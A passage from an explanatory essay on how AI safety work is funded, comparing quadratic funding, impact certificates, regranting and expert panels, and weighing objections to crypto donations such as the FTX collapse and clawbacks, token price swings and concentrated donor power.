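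The rest of the conversation was good evidence for the sceptics. The participants disagreed about whether interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, mainly helps safety or mainly makes models more capable. One was happy to release models without safety training, and another thought this would make misuse easier. It is hard to see why anyone should trust the ranking that a vote among these people would have produced.

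### What people have actually tried

The biggest quadratic funding experiment close to AI safety was EA Community Choice, which Manifund ran in August and September 2024. It funded projects that help people in effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and includes many AI safety researchers. Manifund (2024) gave members between $100 and $800 each to donate, depending on their involvement in the movement, up to a total of $100,000. It then divided another $100,000 by quadratic funding. One anonymous donor provided all the money. Manifund worried that a few big grantmakers were missing local knowledge, and said the elegance of the theory also appealed to it.

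Manifund's *EA Community Choice* page lists 79 projects and 340 participants. Members claimed all the money on offer, so the average participant had a little under $300 to give. At least one couple spent three evenings deciding how to divide $600.

It is unclear how much went to AI safety, but it was well under $200,000, because the organisers' examples of suitable projects included animal welfare groups, forecasting tools and general EA conferences as well as AI Safety Camp and a co-working space for AI safety in Serbia. The round was also a poor test of the theory, because participants were spending money they had been given and could only donate. They were in effect voting on which projects they preferred, and their choices didn't show whether they thought any of the projects was worth paying for.

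Manifund invited donors to fund a similar round restricted to technical AI safety, but nobody appears to have done so. No quadratic round restricted to AI safety seems to have taken place anywhere in 2025 or 2026. The closest by name, a 2025 round described in Gitcoin's *GG23 — AI ImpactQF & Regen Coordination*, was unrelated to AI safety and used two AI models to help evaluate 50 ecological and social projects.

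Impact certificates have had a few more trials. Manifund lists 12 projects in a market tied to the AI Worldviews Contest, in which Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays on AI risk. This is the only one of Manifund's six listed rounds that was solely about AI. A contest suits certificates because the sponsor has already promised prizes, so investors only have to guess who will win. But it is unclear how much investors put in or got back.

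The market for ACX Grants 2024 was larger, with 86 projects. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs ACX Grants. He gave some applicants ordinary grants and offered the others a place in the market, which covered many subjects besides AI alignment. The prospective buyers were the next ACX Grants round, the Long-Term Future Fund, two other EA funds and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. This seems to be the closest Tallinn's giving has come to impact certificates. But the buyers had only "expressed interest" in paying a year later, and it is unclear whether any did. ACX Grants ran again in 2025, so at least one prospective buyer had money to spend.

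A separate project, AI Safety Impact Markets, began by letting donors register their gifts on its website. Those with the best records gained more influence over its recommendations to other donors. By late 2023, people with combined annual donation budgets of about $390,000 had expressed interest in using it. The founders hoped to eventually introduce tradable "impact credits", modelled on carbon credits, but there is no clear record of what became of the plan.

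### Compared with regranting

Manifund's regranting programme, which gives chosen individuals a budget to award as grants at their own discretion, has moved far more money. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, including $2.0 million in the cycle that began in spring 2025. Most of this went to AI safety, though some grants went to organ donation and a campaign against killing male chicks. In February 2026 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave $200,000, as much as EA Community Choice distributed in total, to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI.

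Regrantors sometimes pay retroactively too. In November 2025, Ryan Kidd gave about $1,000 to someone who had already presented a poster at an AI governance workshop. The grant involved no certificates or investors.

### Can anyone judge the results?

An AI safety researcher told a co-founder of AI Safety Impact Markets that retroactive funding only helps if people know more about a project's value afterwards. He argued that in technical alignment, nobody can reliably tell whether even finished research brought a solution closer. Later evaluators would compare an early guess with a slightly better informed one and take agreement between them as a sign that the system worked. He was less worried about projects with more visible results, such as campaigns for a pause in AI development.

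The co-founder replied that ordinary grantmakers face the same uncertainty with less information, and that many applicants would leave the field without funding. Both points are fair, but a large market would also change what researchers choose to work on. If buyers pay for success they can recognise within a year, researchers will avoid strange theoretical work that might take ten years. Every version so far has been small, and the critic thought a small version would probably do more good than harm.

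Retroactive funding also rewards luck. Suppose 40 investors with no special knowledge each back three projects, and each project has even odds of success. On average, five of them will see all three succeed and will look like good judges of research. A market with 12 essays has too few projects to separate skill from luck.

### Who gets the surplus?

A commenter on Manifund's announcement argued that a funder who buys certificates at the project's full value can afford fewer projects. In the commenter's example, Alice needs $1 for a project that everyone can see will be worth $10. A normal funder pays $1 and comes out $9 ahead. A funder who instead buys the certificate for what the project turned out to be worth pays $10, and the $9 goes to either the investor or Alice.

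The answer was that buyers should pay what they would have granted in advance, divided by the chance of success they would have estimated then. Alice's certificate then costs about $1. The rule fails when the funder and the investor disagree about the chance of success. Bob needs $10, and the funder sees only a 1% chance that his project will be worth $100, so it would have granted nothing. An investor sees a much better chance, pays Bob and turns out to be right. The rule gives the funder no sensible price, even though the market is meant to reward investors like this one. Others replied that ACX Grants had already had the chance to fund the obvious bargains before the market opened, which makes Alice's case less likely.

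### Sharing gains but not harms

The most serious objection to retroactive funding in AI safety is that it can make harmful projects profitable to fund. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of doing $40,000 worth of good and a 50% chance of doing $100,000 worth of harm. On average it does $30,000 of harm, so a careful grantmaker would turn it down. But an investor could buy the project's certificate for $15,000, sell it for $40,000 if the project succeeds, and lose only the $15,000 if it does harm, for an average profit of $5,000. Such projects are plausible because research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable.

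The Hypercerts Foundation requires certificates to include negative effects, so evaluators can at least count the harm. But the price of a certificate can't fall below zero, and the investor never has to pay for the harm. Buyers could announce that they will pay nothing for projects that were reckless at the start, even if they happened to turn out well. For this to work, investors would have to believe the buyers, and the buyers would have to work out how risky a project had looked a year earlier. That would bring back much of the guesswork that retroactive funding was supposed to remove.

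### Do small donors know enough?

Quadratic funding depends on donors knowing something that the sponsor does not. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed Gitcoin rounds, and six complained that quadratic funding favoured popular projects. One said that donors don't have time to read all the descriptions, so the money goes to projects whose names they remember. If that happens with open-source software, which many of the donors use, it would probably be worse with alignment theory.

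The objection is much weaker for services. Someone who has taken an AI safety course or worked in a shared office knows whether it helped, perhaps better than a grantmaker in another country. Manifund advised members to give according to how much value they had personally got from a project, and quadratic funding can use that kind of knowledge. Experts can also vet projects before a round opens, as Gitcoin's experts do, though this returns part of the decision to them.

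### Who decides, when and on what evidence

| Method | Who decides | When | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic funding | Many small donors, after organisers vet the projects | Usually before the work | Personal experience and reputation |
| Impact certificates | Investors, then a buyer | Before the work and again afterwards | Forecasts, then results |
| Regranting | One trusted person | Usually before the work | Knowledge of the field and the applicant |
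| Expert panel | Reviewers and a board | Before the work | Detailed proposals and the team's record |

The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs with outside partners, uses an expert panel to choose its grants. According to AISI, it received over 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60. The programme has £27 million available for alignment research, over a hundred times the budget of EA Community Choice.

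The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges are not quadratic, because they pay a fixed rate per outside dollar. One donor who gives $1,000 attracts as much matching money as a hundred who give $10 each. Quadratic funding would move decisions from experts to a crowd, but impact certificates would do this much less than their supporters suggest. Investors in the certificates choose which projects to back by predicting what grantmakers at the Long-Term Future Fund or the Survival and Flourishing Fund will like a year later, so the same few grantmakers still decide what counts as good AI safety work.

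## What are the objections to funding public goods with crypto money?

Crypto fortunes have paid for far more AI safety work than quadratic funding or impact certificates have, so the objections that matter most in practice are about the fortunes. One is that a donor may be giving away other people's money, as FTX, a big new donor to AI safety groups, turned out to be doing in 2022.

### The money may belong to someone else

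The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 as part of the charitable foundation of FTX, a crypto exchange. At its launch, the FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle manage $1 billion. Most of the foundation's money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and the safe development of AI was one of the fund's main interests. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023). About $20 million of that went to AI. The amount earmarked for AI safety later reached $30 million, according to New York Times reporting cited in *How FTX's collapse impacts AI*. FTX also invested $500 million in Anthropic.

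FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned the same day, saying that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. FTX had only 0.1% of the bitcoin and 1.2% of the ether that its customers believed it held, according to a company statement in Blocktrainer's *FTX customers to get all their money back plus interest*. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund. A jury convicted him of fraud, and he received a 25-year prison sentence, according to Today in the Markets' *Failed crypto giant FTX has recovered billions more than it needs*.

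The managers who took over the bankrupt company then tried to get its donations back for the customers. US bankruptcy law often allows this even if the charity did nothing wrong, because a donor receives nothing of equal value in return for a gift. *FTX Examiner Report* quotes a court-appointed examiner who found that FTX had made over 1,200 charitable donations. The estate had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing them. It pursued the largest donations first and concluded that the smallest would cost more to recover than they were worth.

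Repaying was fairly easy for groups that still had the money. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical AI safety research, had received $1.25 million and spent little of it. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) said the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and ARC returned the grant in 2024, less its legal and administrative costs. Effective Ventures' British and American charities, which housed several effective altruism projects, repaid $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX in 2022, according to *EV updates*. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports researchers working on catastrophic risks, also gave everything back, as it announced. FTX's estate wanted information about another $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's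 Payment to AI Nonprofit*, but the outcome is unclear.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, had a much harder time. Its head, Oliver Habryka, wrote that it had received about $4 million in grants and had spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed. Lightcone offered a large part of its remaining assets to the estate, which was collecting money to repay FTX's victims, but the estate refused and sued. According to Lightcone's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, it eventually returned about half of its FTX funding and spent another 15% on legal fees. Tallinn, another crypto donor, and an associated organisation put up $1.7 million towards the settlement, partly as an advance. Tallinn now expects to pay only half of what the S-process recommends for Lightcone until the withheld half adds up to $1.29 million.

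The FTX estate can no longer sue most American grantees. Its deadline passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, except where it had already filed a complaint or the grantee had agreed to extend the deadline. Grantees abroad may be open to lawsuits for longer under their own countries' laws.

FTX may not have needed the charities' money to repay its customers. It owed creditors about $11.2 billion and expected to have at least $14.5 billion to distribute, according to Euronews (2024). The $70 million from non-profits was less than half a percent of that total. A court approved a plan under which 98% of creditors would get about 119% of their claims, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Creditors Will Earn 119% Profit in Bankruptcy Settlement*. The estate raised $884 million by selling about two-thirds of its Anthropic shares, according to the New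 York Times report in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). That was over twelve times what it had collected from the charities.

But nobody knew this in 2022, and "repaid in full" overstates what customers got back. The plan fixed claims at their November 2022 value, so customers missed the later rise in crypto prices. Many had also sold their claims to investors, who bid as little as 10 cents on the dollar, according to Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024). Sunil Kavuri, a customer who lost $2 million and campaigned for the others, told of suicides, depression and divorces during the wait (quoted in McGrath 2025). The expired deadline for lawsuits also doesn't settle whether keeping grant money is right. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* is by a grantee who had about $6,000 left from a $33,000 grant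 and decided that keeping stolen money would be wrong even though nobody could sue for it any more.

None of this taints crypto wealth in general. Buterin's and Tallinn's coins were their own, and charities that took money from Bernard Madoff, whose fraud had nothing to do with crypto, ended up in the same position as FTX's grantees. Still, FTX was valued at $32 billion while missing nearly all of its customers' bitcoin, so there is good reason to be more careful with a donor whose fortune is new and sits inside a company that holds other people's deposits. An AI safety group can't audit such a donor, but it can avoid spending a large grant in the first few months.

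### Token prices move grant budgets

Crypto money can also lose its value quickly without any fraud. Optimism's first four retroactive rounds distributed over 71 million of its OP tokens, according to *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues. That pays about $142 million for the work if a token is worth $2, but only about $14 million if it is worth 20 cents. Tallinn's pledge had the same weakness because it was tied to the price of ether.

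Gitcoin's budgets have also varied a lot. Its first round in 2019 distributed $38,000 and its fifteenth $4.4 million, but the matching pool for its 2025 open-source round was $600,000. These rounds covered different sets of projects, and sponsors decide how much to give for each round, so token prices probably explain only part of the variation.

Swings like these can be hard on grantees. Lightcone says FTX encouraged it to expand aggressively. After FTX collapsed and another big funder withdrew, Lightcone cut its annual spending from $8 million to $3 million.

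A charity can protect itself from a fall in price by selling donated tokens immediately. Suppose it receives $5 million in tokens and spends $1 million a year. If it sells everything, it has five years of funding. If it sells only enough for the first year and the price then falls by 80%, the remaining $4 million becomes $800,000, and the charity runs out of money before the end of the second year. If the price doubles instead, the remaining tokens would fund eight more years. Most charities should still sell, because the harm of closing within two years outweighs the benefit of a bigger reserve. A spending limit, like the one that came with MIRI's MakerDAO tokens, stops a charity from spending a windfall too fast. An endowment does much the same over a longer period, as long as it isn't kept in crypto.

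Protocol treasuries can't easily copy this, because a project that sold most of its own tokens would push down the price and alarm other holders. Some programmes spread payments out instead. Protocol Guild, which supports people who maintain Ethereum's core software, has distributed over $30 million to more than 190 contributors by releasing donations gradually. This makes income steadier, but whoever holds the unreleased tokens still bears the risk that their price falls.

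A foundation with all its money in one technology company has a similar problem, because shares also crash. Crypto is worse because its prices swing more and tend to fall together, so a second crypto donor is a poor backup for the first. If an AI safety group gets its grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in dollars, a crash won't reduce the value of this year's grant, but it could reduce next year's, and the group can't do much about that.

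### Who paid for the Shiba Inu gift?

Selling quickly protects the charity at the expense of other holders. After Buterin gave over 50 trillion Shiba Inu tokens to the Indian relief fund, the token's price fell by 33% and its market value by nearly $4 billion (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021, *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?*). Two other joke coins he donated, Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, fell by 44% and 57%. Some holders attacked him online, though others praised the gift.

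The $4 billion overstates what the gift cost them, since it is a nominal value, like the one FLI put on its tokens. Ether had also dropped 10% in 24 hours. If Shiba Inu would have fallen 10% anyway, the donation accounts for a further drop of about a quarter, or a little under $3 billion on paper. Even that estimate may be too high, since joke coins usually swing more than ether.

The charities' cash did come from real people, though. Shiba Inu earned no profits, so every dollar FLI raised by selling it came from someone who could only get the money back from a later buyer. A founder who donates a large block of shares may also push down the price, but shares carry a claim on future profits, so the objection is much stronger for joke coins. It barely applies to MIRI's 1,050 ETH, a gift far too small to move the market.

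Shiba Inu's anonymous creator had warned holders, writing that there was "no greatness without vulnerability" and that the coin would grow and survive as long as Buterin didn't sell. Buterin had not asked for the tokens, and the creator's hope that he would keep them did not oblige him to. It is hard to see why people who bet that he wouldn't sell had a better claim to the money than a charity.

They had a better case for asking the charities to sell slowly. Kris Marszalek, the chief executive of the exchange Crypto.com, gave this advice, and the relief fund said it was looking for ways to avoid harming small investors. But a charity that sells slowly takes on the risk that the price will crash before it finishes. The relief fund also had an urgent need for the money because hospitals were short of oxygen. FLI had no such emergency, so its main reason for selling quickly was fear of a crash,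 which was a good reason with a token like this.

### Private fortunes set public priorities

A few unelected rich people decide which dangers from AI get attention. Open funding mechanisms spread some of this power, as their supporters argue, by letting more people choose between projects, but the sponsor usually still picks the cause and the total amount. Sponsors' matching money made up about 86% of what projects received in Gitcoin's 2025 open-source round, and one anonymous donor funded all of EA Community Choice.

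The FTX Future Fund shows how little this kind of openness can change. In *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022), the fund promised a "decentralized approach" and invited 21 part-time grantmakers, with typical budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars. It later brought in over a hundred. The programme still depended on one fortune and could not continue once that fortune was gone.

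Voting power is often concentrated too. Other Internet's *Positive Sum Worlds* compares voting by token holdings to early American democracy, when property requirements left only 6% of the population eligible to vote. Optimism tries to avoid this by giving each member of its Citizens' House one vote on retroactive rewards, however many tokens they own. But its first retroactive round had only 24 voters, so a small group still made the decisions.

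The people who design a round also have power. As dwddao and colleagues point out, Arrow's impossibility theorem proves that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. The theorem doesn't strictly cover quadratic funding, where people give money instead of ranking options. But a designer still has to decide, for example, whether friends who support each other's projects are cooperating or cheating, and that decision changes who gets paid.

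Donors outside crypto have the same power. Lightcone says that Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, will no longer fund it, even though most of the Open Philanthropy staff who work on AI safety think LessWrong is well worth funding. Lightcone is a disappointed applicant, but if its account is right, Moskovitz's concern for his reputation outweighed the judgement of the experts he pays. In 2023 Buterin and Jed McCaleb, another crypto founder, gave Lightcone $1 million each, which helped it survive. Crypto donors may therefore be an AI safety group's best protection against depending on a single donor outside crypto, but they don't make the field more democratic. Donors can choose to give up their power, as Buterin did with FLI, though he may now regret it.

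### Whose public goods?

"Public goods" in crypto often means things useful to one blockchain's users. Ethereum's funding programmes have distributed over $150 million, according to dwddao and colleagues. One commenter asked what outcomes that money was supposed to produce. Another, Will Ruddick of the Grassroots Economics Foundation, asked who "the public" was. He wrote that where he lives, public goods are things like running water and open clinics. Other Internet goes further and argues that token holders' only real common interest is the price.

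A network can reasonably pay for the software it runs on, but calling that software a public good suggests something broader. Other Internet would define public goods by their positive externalities, meaning benefits to people outside the group that pays. Its main example, that cryptocurrencies brought public-key encryption to a mass audience, is doubtful because web browsers were using it to protect online shopping long before Bitcoin.

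AI safety fits the broader definition well, because a reliable way to stop AI systems from deceiving people would benefit almost everyone. But a protocol treasury has little reason to pay for the research, since its token holders would gain no more than anyone else. AI safety groups may therefore apply to "public goods" programmes that were not meant to fund their work.

A broader definition would also make grants harder to judge. In Optimism's first retroactive funding round, voters couldn't tell how much more valuable one project was than another. In the third, voters had too much work. The fourth used metrics, which saved effort but biased the results toward some projects.

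Combining the votes is also difficult. Suppose five evaluators give a project scores of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 100. The median is 3 and the average is 22. Because one extreme score has little effect on the median, it is the better choice if the fifth evaluator is a friend of the applicant, but the worse one if the fifth is the only evaluator who understands the project. Optimism found that median voting resisted conflicts of interest but made rewards too equal, with the top 1% of projects receiving only six times as much as the median project.

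Any funder can face conflicts of interest, but they are a serious problem in AI safety because the experts tend to know each other. The S-process favours projects that one evaluator loves, so it has to be strict about evaluators' friendships with applicants. Lightcone says that about half of the Recommenders have had to recuse themselves from evaluating its applications, which substantially reduces its funding. Lightcone also helped to build the S-process software, so the people who maintain the process depend on its funding decisions.

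The allocation bond, which dwddao and colleagues discuss, would have funders stake their own money on the grants they choose. They would profit if later evaluators judged the work valuable and lose the stake otherwise. That would discourage careless favours, but in AI safety the later evaluators would probably come from the same circle of friends.
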